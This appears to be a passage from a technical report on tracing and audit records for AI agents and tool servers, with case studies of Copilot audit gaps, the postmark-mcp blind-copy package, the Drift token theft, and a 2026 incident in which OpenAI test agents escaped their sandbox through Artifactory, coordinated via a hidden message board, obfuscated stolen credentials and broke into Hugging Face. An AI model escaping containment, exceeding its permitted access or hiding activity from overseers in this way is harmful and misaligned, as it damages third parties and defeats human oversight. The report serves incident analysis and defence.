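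Cole (2025), in *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions*, lists seven implementations that used the plain names before the rule existed, including the official C# and Python toolkits. SEP-414 applies only when a host chooses to send a trace identifier. It doesn't require hosts to send one or servers to record it.

A gateway that routes requests by their headers won't find an identifier that is only in `_meta`. A related proposal, SEP-2028, deals with forwarding `_meta` values to the headers.

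### Current status and support

OpenTelemetry has not finished its conventions for generative AI and MCP, which it marks as "Development". Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that names and structures could still change and that the project had announced no date for a stable version. In June the project moved both sets to a separate repository, `semantic-conventions-genai`, and a page at the old address, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now directs readers there. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the new repository still had no official release on 21 August.

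OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says that libraries following version 1.36.0 or earlier should keep doing so until their users opt in to the newer names. Two firms may therefore record the same fact under different names, and a single firm's records may use different names before and after an upgrade. The trace-id doesn't have this problem, because W3C settled its format in 2020.

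The available figures on support for tracing are indirect. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that use MCP servers and found that 81.1% used an official toolkit. At least two of those toolkits can pass on trace identifiers, so many developers could probably add tracing with little effort. The 81.1% figure does not measure how many have done so or how often their traces are complete.

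According to Google Cloud's documentation, eleven Google products, including BigQuery and Compute Engine, have remote MCP servers that can write spans. Each server writes at most one span per tool call, with nothing about the steps inside the tool, and none for other requests. It writes the span only if the request passes authentication, authorization and Google's other internal checks. Someone investigating a stolen credential would therefore have to look in other logs for the attempts that Google refused.

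Elsewhere, developers often have to fill gaps in the traces themselves. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, says its automatic instrumentation for Node.js records web requests and database queries but not MCP tool calls, so developers must write those spans by hand. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, fills in the conversation, the tool and the call identifier, but according to Honeycomb, another monitoring company, it sets no agent name and uses its own span names. Honeycomb's display groups spans by agent name and labels those without one "Unknown". If a sub-agent inherits its parent's name, users can't tell the two apart in the display.

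### Prompts, arguments and results

By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the system prompt, the messages to and from the model, the list of available tools, and the arguments and results of tool calls. An operator has to opt in to each. OpenTelemetry's stated reasons are that this material is often sensitive and large, storing it costs money, regulations may restrict it, and the engineers who read operational data shouldn't necessarily be able to read customers' conversations.

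These are good reasons, but the default omits most of what someone investigating the refund needs. A default trace shows that `issue_refund` succeeded at 14:03:02 and how long it took. It does not show `rf_29` or that the server returned two accounts for `find_account`.

With the options on, an investigator could use the shop's trace to distinguish the three explanations for the mistake. The `execute_tool` span for `find_account` records the result the host received from the database firm, and the next `chat` span records the input messages the host sent to the model.

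- If the tool result lists only account 4471, the database firm's server is the likely culprit.
- If the tool result lists both accounts and the input messages only one, the host's code cut the list.
- If both contain both accounts, the model chose.

Libraries may shorten or filter the messages they record, so an investigator would also have to check that the host's library hadn't removed the second account from the record.

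OpenTelemetry considers recording content directly on spans best suited to settings such as testing, where volumes are manageable and either privacy rules don't apply or the storage complies with them. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference on the span. Libraries that support such uploads should perform them whether or not the span is kept after sampling, so a prompt may be stored even when its trace is not. In April 2026 the conventions still had a "TODO" where a common format for the reference should be. Until there is one, each operator has to devise its own way to link spans and stored prompts in both directions.

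### Where a trace breaks

A server without tracing software ignores the identifier. The W3C standard requires software that receives a `traceparent` to send it on, but this applies only to software that follows the standard. If the returns firm ignores the identifier, the shop's trace ends at `d47b`, and the payment request has either no trace-id or a new one.

Some firms deliberately restart the trace by replacing the incoming trace-id with their own. W3C discusses one privacy reason for this, which is that a shared identifier lets a downstream firm connect requests with each other and guess who sent them. It also discusses abuse, since an outsider could forge identifiers, or mark every request for recording and run up the firm's monitoring bill. W3C wants restarts to be rare, but its example of an acceptable one is an authentication request that crosses to or from an external service. The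 refund investigation depends on keeping the link across this kind of boundary between companies.

Even an unbroken trace may be split across separate stores. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe a trace that starts in the host, passes through the tool server to whatever the server calls, and appears as one tree. That works if every component exports its spans to the same store, but the shop and the returns firm would normally each use their own. The shop's store would then contain `a1f0` to `d47b` without the spans beneath them, which would be in the returns firm's store as `e59a` and `f60c`, separated from their parent. The two firms could assemble the tree by exchanging spans with the same trace-id, but one would have to ask before the other deleted its spans. Google's servers are a partial exception, because customers can see the server's span in Google's own trace viewer.

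A trace can also break when work finishes after the tool call returns. Under MCP's Tasks extension, a server can answer a call immediately with a task handle, which the client uses to fetch the outcome later. Suppose the returns firm queues refunds this way and pays them overnight. The server's span ends at 14:03 with a success status, although the server has only accepted the job. The payment appears in the same trace only if the firm's developers saved the trace-id with the job. If another agent run collects the outcome the next day, its calls have a new trace-id, and the task handle is the only link between the two runs. A refund that waits overnight for an employee's confirmation can be split across traces in the same way.

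### Sampling

Storing every span is expensive, so busy systems keep a sample. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes two methods. Head sampling decides whether to keep a trace at or near its start, usually from the trace-id and a chosen percentage. Tail sampling waits until most or all of the spans have arrived, so it can keep, for example, every trace that contains an error. According to OpenTelemetry, 1% or less of the data quite commonly represents the rest very accurately in high-volume systems. Such a sample is accurate for averages, such as the average response time, but it may not include the trace of a single case, such as Dana Reyes's refund.

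How much survives depends on whether the components decide together. Suppose four components handle each request, and each keeps 10% of its records by its own independent choice. The chance that all four keep the record of a given request is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

The chance that all four discard it is 0.9⁴, or about 65.6%. If the first component decides and the other three follow, all four records survive for 10% of requests. For 10,000 requests, the expected numbers are:

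| | Independent decisions | All follow the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests with all four records | 1 | 1,000 |
| Requests with some of the records | 3,438 | 0 |
| Requests with no record | 6,561 | 9,000 |
| Records stored in total | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Coordinating the sampling decisions produces a thousand times as many complete traces for the same storage. Independent decisions can still be better for showing that somebody called a particular tool, because they leave at least a fragment of about a third of requests, and a fragment can be enough. An investigator needs the whole chain to establish how an agent got from a lookup to a payment.

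OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends that most deployments follow the caller's decision by default. Each server keeps its span if the caller's "sampled" flag is on and drops it if the flag is off. This default is harder to rely on between companies. W3C treats the flag as a recommendation because the caller may be abusive or have a bug, or the receiving server may be under a heavier load than the caller.

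Following the flag also lets the caller control whether the server records evidence. Google's MCP servers write a span only when the flag is on. If an attacker took over the shop's host and switched the flag off in every request, neither Google's servers nor any server with the recommended default would write spans for the attacker's calls. A server whose actions must be accounted for needs a record that doesn't depend on the flag.

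Tail sampling would probably miss the refund too, because its usual rules keep errors and slow requests, and every call in the trace succeeded at normal speed. Tail sampling can also select by attribute, so an operator could keep every trace that contains `issue_refund`. But the operator would need to know in advance which tools can do harm.

### Traces and audit records

An audit record has to exist for every action that matters and identify who was responsible. The difference from a trace is easiest to see in what the returns firm would hold about `issue_refund`:

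| | Span with default settings | Audit record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exists for | Requests that the sampler keeps | Every request, including refused ones |
| Caller | A link to the calling span | The shop's credential, and the user if the shop sends one |
| Action | Tool name, status, duration | `rf_29`, account 4471, $84, paid |
| Permission | Nothing | The rule that allowed the refund |
| Lasts for | As long as the firm wants it for troubleshooting | The period set by law, contract or policy |

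An operator can narrow the gap by switching off sampling, recording arguments and keeping spans for years. OpenTelemetry advises against sampling where regulation prohibits dropping data, unless the operator can send the data left out of the sample to cheap storage. These measures would be expensive and still wouldn't establish who wrote each span.

The standard `traceparent` has no signature, and a server that continues a trace accepts the identifier it receives. W3C warns that a malicious caller could forge matching trace-ids and make monitoring data unusable. Someone who learned the refund's trace-id could send unrelated calls under it, and those calls would appear in the refund's trace tree.

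Operators also edit spans before storing them. Spans often pass through the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that receives and forwards them. Honeycomb tells customers how to use the Collector to fill in missing agent names, rename spans and filter out sensitive content. These edits make the data more useful to engineers, but the stored agent name may then come from a configuration file rather than the agent. Signed entries or records captured by the operating system would be stronger evidence of origin.

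The better use of tracing in an investigation is to join audit records that the firms keep separately. Sampling can discard spans without discarding the identifier, because a host that isn't recording still sends `traceparent`, with the flag set to `00`. Every component can therefore write the trace-id into every audit record, even if it keeps no spans at all. The tool servers' entries for the refund would then look like this:

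```
14:02:41 database D1  trace 5d2f, parent 91ce: find_account "Dana Reyes" -> 4417, 4471
14:02:49 returns R1   trace 5d2f, parent 3ab7: open_refund 4471, $84 -> rf_29
14:03:02 returns R2   trace 5d2f, parent d47b: issue_refund rf_29 -> paid, ref p-552
```

The database firm's lookup and the returns firm's refund now share a trace-id, so an investigator can ask each firm for everything recorded under it. The firms don't need a shared store to answer. The parent identifier also replaces the old combination of session identifier and request number, because it matches a server's entry to one call in the host's record.

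Tracing also helps distinguish repeated calls. If the host loses the reply to `issue_refund` and tries again, the second attempt should have a new parent identifier, so two entries at the returns firm would clearly show two attempts. The pkg.go.dev library copies a request's metadata before adding the trace fields so that a retry doesn't pick up the old values.

The handle links calls that used the same draft, while the trace-id can be used to find everything that one agent run did, including read-only calls such as `find_account`. Neither necessarily covers a whole conversation, since each message from Reyes may start a new trace. To link the whole conversation, the shop needs `gen_ai.conversation.id`, which its developers may have to add if they manage the conversation history in their own code. The Go library can pass this identifier to tool servers in `baggage`, so that the servers can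 record it too.

Even when trace-ids match, the arguments, times and payment references should also agree, because anyone could have sent the identifier. A firm that restarts traces at its boundary can preserve the link by writing the incoming trace-id next to the new one in its audit record, which adds 32 characters per entry.

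## Copilot, postmark-mcp and Drift: incidents in which a supplier's component controlled the record

A shared trace-id is useful only if each component writes a correct entry. In three incidents in 2025, customers depended on a supplier's component to do this. Microsoft's Copilot left file names out of its customers' audit logs. An email tool server called postmark-mcp secretly copied messages to an outside address. Attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chat agent for websites, and used them to export data from many companies' accounts.

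### Microsoft 365 Copilot: audit entries without the file

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching and reading their company's own files and email. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file without recording which one. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman found the fault by accident while trying to produce audit entries to test a new product feature. A user could also cause it on purpose, simply by asking Copilot to leave the link to the file out of its summary.

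Copilot should have recorded the access. When an employee opens a document directly, SharePoint, Microsoft's file store, logs a file-access event under the employee's name. When Copilot reads the document for the employee, a Copilot entry called `CopilotInteraction` replaces that event. Korman considers this correct, since the employee never opened the file. But it leaves the customer's audit log with only one entry that can name the file. According to Microsoft's documentation, that entry identifies the user and the time, and its `AccessedResources` field lists every file or email that Copilot accessed for its answer.

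Pistachio describes the resulting log as empty. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) is more exact: the event existed but lacked the file's name. For an invented employee, the difference would look like this:

```
expected  09:14  m.olsen  CopilotInteraction  AccessedResources: Q2-report.docx, read
written   09:14  m.olsen  CopilotInteraction  AccessedResources: none
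```

The second entry is misleading because it looks like a record of an ordinary question that Copilot answered without reading any file. A customer who checked the log for missing entries would not find one. The pattern suggests that Copilot filled in the field from the links in its answer and not from the files it had read, but Korman could only test Copilot from outside.

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, described the fault at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, almost a year before Korman reported it. Anyone who followed the conference could have tried to exploit it in that time. *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) reports Bargury's warning that attackers could use Copilot to take data without producing logs. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists a demonstration of reaching sensitive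 content "without leaving a trace".

Microsoft began changing Copilot's behaviour within a week of Korman's report and gave 17 August as the date of the full fix. It rated the fault "important", one level below "critical", and did not issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track flaws. Microsoft first told Korman that CVEs were for fixes that required customers to act. When Korman replied that this contradicted its published policy, Microsoft cited the rating instead. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, the company had promised a year earlier to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. Korman concedes that the policy allowed Microsoft to withhold a CVE for an "important" flaw, but disagrees with the policy.

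On 14 August Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. It had disclosed a similar gap in 2024, when it told administrators in *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions* that the same field had been empty in entries about meetings and that an update would fill it. Customers who read that notice knew not to rely on their older entries. In 2025 customers had to learn of the gap from Korman's article or the press.

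After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to find a recent document about problems with Copilot's audit records and summarise it without a link. The audit entry listed the files that Copilot had consulted. This is good evidence that the fix works for new entries, but it didn't repair the old ones. Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit entries for only 180 days by default. On the day of the fix, a company with default settings had no entries from before 18 February 2025, so it had already lost those from the first six months after Bargury's talk.

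When an audit entry lists no files, a stored copy of the Copilot conversation may sometimes help identify them. Microsoft's training material says that audit entries don't contain prompts or responses and refers administrators to its legal-search tools for those. Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses* says that copies of conversations go into the company's mailboxes and that the customer's own policy determines how long they are kept. An investigator could use the user and time in the audit entry to find the conversation, then work out from the summary which file Copilot had read. This is practical for one suspected employee but much less so for everyone in a large company. Office 365 for IT Pros found that the stored copies also listed the files, but thought that Microsoft had changed their contents, so older copies may not have the list.

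Nobody outside Microsoft can establish how many log entries were wrong. Korman argues that any organisation with Copilot licences probably has an inaccurate log, because the fault could occur by chance. Its accidental discovery shows that it didn't require a malicious user, but not how often it occurred. Korman couldn't produce a screenshot of an accidental case because Copilot had truncated the chat in its history.

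A related gap appeared within weeks in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how researchers changed a test agent's settings, waited 24 hours and looked for the audit log entries described in Microsoft's documentation. Sharing the agent, publishing it, changing how users sign in and changing the settings of its separate conversation log had left no entries. Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous users and switched off its conversation log without either change appearing in the audit log. Copilot's ordinary entries wouldn't have shown the conversations that followed, because those entries require a signed-in user.

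Microsoft restored all four kinds of entry by October 2025, but in November Datadog found that two had stopped appearing reliably. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog reports no attack that used the gap. For the affected weeks, a customer can still find out from sign-in logs who used Copilot Studio, but not which of these settings they changed.

### postmark-mcp: a hidden recipient

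Companies use Postmark to send invoices, password resets and other email from their software. Postmark had the code for a tool server on GitHub that let agents send email through the service. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to Postmark copied that code, named it `postmark-mcp` and published it on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark says it had not published its own server on npm. Fifteen versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to an address at a domain that appeared to be one of the developer's other projects.

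This supplier provided only code. Customers installed the package and ran it with their own Postmark credentials, so they had no supplier's server log to ask for. The tool server should have recorded the extra recipient, since it was the component that added it, but the developer decided what the server would log. The other records differed in whether they could reveal the copy:

| Record | Who held it | Sign of the extra recipient |
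| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript | The company running the agent | None: a normal call and a successful result |
| Tool server's log | The same company, if it captured the server's output | Only if the developer had chosen to write one |
| Outgoing email log | The email service and its customer | The blind-copy address |
| Delivered email | The intended recipient | None, because mail systems hide blind copies |
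| Package code | Anyone with version 1.0.16 or later | The added line |

The transcript accurately showed that the agent had called the tool to send an email to a certain person and that the tool had sent it, but it did not show the blind copy. According to Koi, the security company that found the change, an AI assistant would see only a working email tool. A trace would not have exposed the copy either. A blind copy is one more field in the same request to the email service, so versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have produced the same spans with the same names.

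Koi and Postmark both told users to search their email logs. The email service had to receive the blind-copy address to deliver to it, and the malicious package couldn't edit the service's records afterwards. The log entry alone doesn't show whether the customer wanted the copy, because the request carried the customer's valid credential. If the agent's call in the transcript has no blind copy but the same message in the email log does, something between the host and the email service added it.

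Once somebody has found the fault, a company that knows when it installed version 1.0.16 can also use the transcript to list what the developer may have received, because it contains the text of each email the agent asked the tool to send. Without transcripts, the company depends on how much of each message its email log keeps, and for how long.

Koi discovered the change by monitoring packages, without needing any victim's logs. Its software flagged the new behaviour in version 1.0.16, and its researchers then read the code. Koi contacted the developer, who didn't reply and deleted the package from npm. Existing installations were unaffected and continued to send blind copies of emails.

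Security companies could still identify the package. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, an entry in its software database, gives a fingerprint of version 1.0.18 that a company can compare with its own files. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) marks every version from 1.0.16 onwards as malicious. A company can learn from these entries what a particular version did, but not which version it ran or when it installed that version.

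The company needs its own files for that, and the advice it received put them at risk. Koi and Postmark both told users to remove the package immediately, and neither suggested saving a copy first. Stopping the server was urgent, but a company that deleted the folder without copying it may have destroyed its best evidence of the version and installation date. Its developers' change history might still contain both, if they had listed the package there.

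Estimates of the damage are little more than guesses. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use and counted each of those as one organisation, giving 300. If each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the developer would have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails daily. The Hacker News (2025) reports a total of 1,643 downloads. Using that figure instead would hardly change the result, since 20% of 1,643 is 329. The uncertainty comes from the 20% and the number of emails per organisation, for which Koi offers no data.

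The Hacker News dates the package's first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, whereas Koi warns of tools that stay legitimate for months before turning malicious. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* covered Koi's report of 25 September, so the copying became public after about eight days. It continued for each user until they stopped running the package.

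Postmark was best placed to replace these guesses with a count, because it could have searched its records of all its customers' outgoing emails for the hidden address. Its public statement gives no number and leaves the search to each customer. It remains unknown how many of the emails the developer read, or why the developer added the line.

### Salesloft Drift: valid tokens in the wrong hands

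Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, owns Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep customer records and support tickets. The connection used OAuth tokens, which let one service act in another on a customer's behalf without a password. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that Salesloft held these tokens, so a break-in at its cloud account was enough to open its customers' Salesforce accounts.

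The Record reports the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned incident-response company that Salesloft hired. Between March and June 2025 the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where it kept its code. They also got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens. From 8 August until at least 18 August they used the tokens to export data from Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

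No transcript could have recorded the thefts, because the attackers used Drift's tokens without going through the chat agent. Salesloft's records from GitHub and Amazon could show how the attackers obtained the tokens, and Salesforce's records could show what they did with them. Salesforce attributed the queries to the user account that each customer had created for Drift. Because the tokens were valid, investigators needed evidence other than the account or token to distinguish the attackers' queries from Drift's own.

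*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), published on 26 August by investigators from Google and Mandiant, reproduces some of the attackers' queries and lists 20 network addresses and four user-agent strings as signs of the attack. A user-agent string is the name by which client software identifies itself. Eighteen of the addresses are exits of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Two of the strings belong to common Python libraries that legitimate software also uses, and a caller can set the string to any text. A match on one of those strings alone would therefore be weak evidence, but a match on the string, address and date together would be hard to explain as legitimate activity.

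Each customer then had to search its own accounts. Most of the places that Larsen and colleagues recommend were open to the customer, but Salesforce and Salesloft controlled some of the evidence:

| Where to look | What it could establish | Who could get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drift's settings page | Which other services the customer had connected | Customer |
| Salesforce login records for the Drift app | When somebody used the token, and from which address | Customer |
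| Salesforce event logs for the Drift user | Unusual activity under Drift's name | Customer |
| Salesforce's `UniqueQuery` events | Which queries ran | Customer |
| A support case with Salesforce | The specific queries the attackers used | Salesforce, on request |
| Logs of every other connected service | Whether the attackers went there too | Customer, service by service |
| Salesloft's GitHub and Amazon records | How the attackers obtained the tokens | Salesloft and its investigators |

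The attackers tried to remove some of this evidence by deleting their bulk export jobs. To export data in bulk, a Salesforce user creates a job, which Salesforce stores as an object that the user can later inspect or delete. Larsen and colleagues report that deleting the jobs did not affect the logs, because the logs are a separate record.

The internet company Cloudflare (2025), one of the affected customers, shows how much the remaining logs could establish. It had Drift on its website and its support tickets in Salesforce. This is its reconstruction of the last day, in UTC:

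```
17 August 2025
11:11:23  attacker logs in from a new address
11:11:55  counts the support cases
11:11:56  starts a bulk export of the cases
11:15:18  export ends
11:15:42  deletes the export job
```

Cloudflare says the deletion hid the primary evidence, and its team rebuilt the attack from the remaining logs. The team dated the first login to 12 August, listed the queries that followed, and concluded that the attackers had taken the text of support cases but no attachments. It then searched that text, found 104 access tokens for Cloudflare's own services, and replaced them all. This is about as complete as a customer's reconstruction can be, and Cloudflare has an experienced security team. Even so, the company warns others that traffic between two outside services can be difficult to log.

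Cloudflare had good logs but began investigating the attack only when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August, eleven days after the first login. Salesloft had cut the connections between Drift and Salesforce on 20 August and posted a notice on its website, but Cloudflare says it had no indication then that this might concern its own account.

The suppliers' early account of the scope was also too narrow. On 26 August Google, relying on what Salesloft had said, stated that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. Two days later Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google runs Workspace, so it could identify those accounts and begin telling their administrators. It now advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to Drift as stolen.

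Customers couldn't rely on a supplier's notification to learn whether they were affected. Elastic received none, but searched anyway because it used Drift. It found that its Salesforce account was unaffected but that one email account was exposed through Drift Email. It would have missed this exposure if it had waited for a notification or searched only Salesforce.

Customers could not reconstruct the whole incident from their own logs. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* notes that when Salesloft published Mandiant's findings, it did not say how the attackers had entered its GitHub account, and no customer's log could show this. Cloudflare could check whether anyone had misused its own 104 tokens, and found no sign of it. If its customers had pasted passwords for other companies' systems into support tickets, only those companies would have records of the passwords being used.

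Cloudflare's timeline also shows that on 9 August, three days before the first login to its Salesforce account, the attackers tested a token that looked like one Cloudflare had issued to a customer. The token didn't work, and Cloudflare doesn't know where they got it. It suggests that the token may have come from another Drift customer, in which case the explanation would be in that company's logs.

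## The Hugging Face intrusion: joining records held by several companies

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of test tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It meant the agents to have no internet access, but they got out through Artifactory, the internal store from which they installed software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion but couldn't tell who was behind it. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but, by its own account, did not connect them with the attack until 20 July.

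### The records and their operators

No session or trace identifier covered the whole attack. The evidence lay in these places:

| Record | Operator | What it could establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning | OpenAI | What each agent did, and the reasons it wrote down |
| Security alerts from the research network | OpenAI | That something unusual had happened there, and when |
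| Artifactory's files and request logs | OpenAI | Messages between agents, and requests that Artifactory relayed to the internet |
| Platform logs | Hugging Face | Which systems, files and credentials the intruders reached |
| Agents' logs on a code sandbox | A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | Commands that the agents ran from the sandbox |
| Files in an account at "Organization 1", an unnamed storage service | A user of that service | Attack code and stolen credentials that the agents stored there |

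OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, so the software's maker, JFrog, would have had no logs of what happened there. The sandbox was a public application for testing exploit code. Modal's chief technology officer said in a statement, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), that the customer had left the sandbox open for anyone on the internet to run code. The agents had found the login for the Organization 1 account in a public archive of leaked text. The owners of the sandbox and the account both held evidence of the attack, although they took no part in it.

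On 12 July an agent working from the sandbox used a forged Hugging Face token to download a private 731 MB file. A few hours later another agent downloaded the same file to OpenAI's network, using Artifactory as a relay. Hugging Face's logs could show that somebody had fetched the file, and the sandbox's logs could show the command behind the first download. Only OpenAI's transcripts could show what task the agents were working on.

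### How Hugging Face recovered the agents' actions

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security signals. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), correlating several of these signals exposed the intrusion. The correlation seems to have come late. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of the later technical report, states that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were not treated as urgently as they should have been.

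The largest body of evidence came from the sandbox at Modal, another company. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while shutting the agents out. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, is a timeline built on these logs. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the passage on method. The investigators mapped the sandbox logs to shell commands (instructions to an operating system) and to submissions to the sandbox's evaluation service. They matched these actions with Hugging Face's logs from its programming interface and from the machines and containers that process uploaded datasets.

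Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, reports 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. According to noze's breakdown, 7,677 of them (44%) took place on 11 July, the day the agents entered production systems.

Hugging Face needed both sets of logs because a command in an attacker's log proves only an attempt. Hugging Face acknowledges that most of the actions achieved nothing, in an extract in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. It could use its own records to determine which had worked. According to noze, Hugging Face used network records to rule out bulk copying of an internal database that the agents had read. The total of 17,613 is still a minimum because Hugging Face retrieved only some of the sandbox's logs.

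Much of the material was unreadable at first because the agents had cut their code and stolen data into pieces, compressed them and scrambled them with a key. An ordinary search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen credentials, and the investigators found the rest after they reproduced the key. A company that had kept every log entry but had not reproduced the key could have left three-quarters of its stolen credentials in use.

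Decoding thousands of payloads by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face turned to language models. It first tried commercial ones, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident, though many of them have less computing power than Hugging Face.

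Hugging Face could not identify the attacker from the reconstruction. On 16 July it wrote that it didn't know which model was behind the agents, and suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. Neither suggestion was right, as OpenAI later attributed most of the activity to an internal research model it had never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face had, however, correctly recognised that the agents seemed to be running on software built for security research.

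### From the first alert to the match

| Date | Event | What the company concluded at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections, in its research network | ExploitGym agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After agent activity crashes Artifactory, an alert leads responders to an unauthorised user and unauthorised software | Somebody had administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
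| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | An unknown party's AI agents were responsible. Hugging Face had informed law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | OpenAI wanted to know whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual identity-related calls involving Artifactory | ExploitGym agents were again behind it. OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face |
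| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | They were probably investigating the same incident |

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders contacted Hugging Face with a routine request to replace some of its credentials. They had found the Organization 1 account while tracing a piece of attack code and saved its files, which included the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. It also reported that it had found OpenAI's Artifactory hostname (the server's network name) and the same Organization 1 account in its evidence.

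The matching credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had left stolen material in public places where an unrelated intruder could have found the same credentials. The shared account was stronger evidence because both companies had traced their attackers to the same storage place. The hostname tied Hugging Face's attacker to OpenAI's own network, and the three pieces of evidence together made coincidence unlikely.

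According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced its connection to the intrusion on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the announcement as supplying the part of the account that Hugging Face couldn't.

According to OpenAI's chronology, it told Hugging Face on the day it found out, and it didn't know for the first nine of the ten days in Tom's Hardware's headline, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The headline could suggest that OpenAI knew throughout. The records that could confirm OpenAI's chronology, such as staff messages from before 20 July, belong to OpenAI.

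### What would have linked the investigations sooner

OpenAI had the earliest chances to catch the problem. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Responders found the board again on 27 June. OpenAI held all the evidence at this stage, but when it rebuilt Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance. By 8 July, the agents had set up a new board.

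OpenAI has since extended its use of monitors that read agents' written reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made this judgement when it already knew the signs of the incident.

Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July was another opportunity, but it described the attack in general terms and gave no hostnames, accounts or network addresses. When Google and Mandiant investigated the Drift thefts, they published such details so that other companies could search their logs for them. OpenAI would probably have recognised its Artifactory hostname immediately if the disclosure had included it. But publicly naming the Organization 1 account could have sent other attackers to the credentials stored there.

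A private comparison would have avoided that risk, and the companies could have made one when OpenAI enquired the next day. But OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, and its report doesn't mention any exchange of evidence at that point or give the date when Hugging Face found the hostname. If Hugging Face already had it on 17 July, a comparison that day would have saved three days.

OpenAI could also have searched its own records without help. By 17 July it knew that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. Less than two weeks earlier it had discovered the takeover of Artifactory, which its agents had been using as a route into its network. OpenAI later dated many of the agents' actions against Hugging Face to the minute, so evidence of them existed. Searching that week's transcripts for Hugging Face's name would probably have been enough. OpenAI presumably saw no reason to do so while it believed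 that its repairs to Artifactory had worked.

Distributed tracing would have been little help, because agents that have broken out of a test have no reason to pass on a trace identifier. Some requests also reached Hugging Face through a public service that takes screenshots of web pages. For those requests, Hugging Face's logs would show the service's address, not OpenAI's. The owner of the Modal sandbox may have had better evidence if the application recorded its callers' addresses, since some of them could have led back to OpenAI's network.

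Evidence connecting OpenAI and Hugging Face was also on the open web. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation by outside researchers, describes how agents stored code in almost a million shortened web links, arranged in chains. One chain decoded to a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's Artifactory. The researchers came across the links in September, after three of them learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their startup's product in June.

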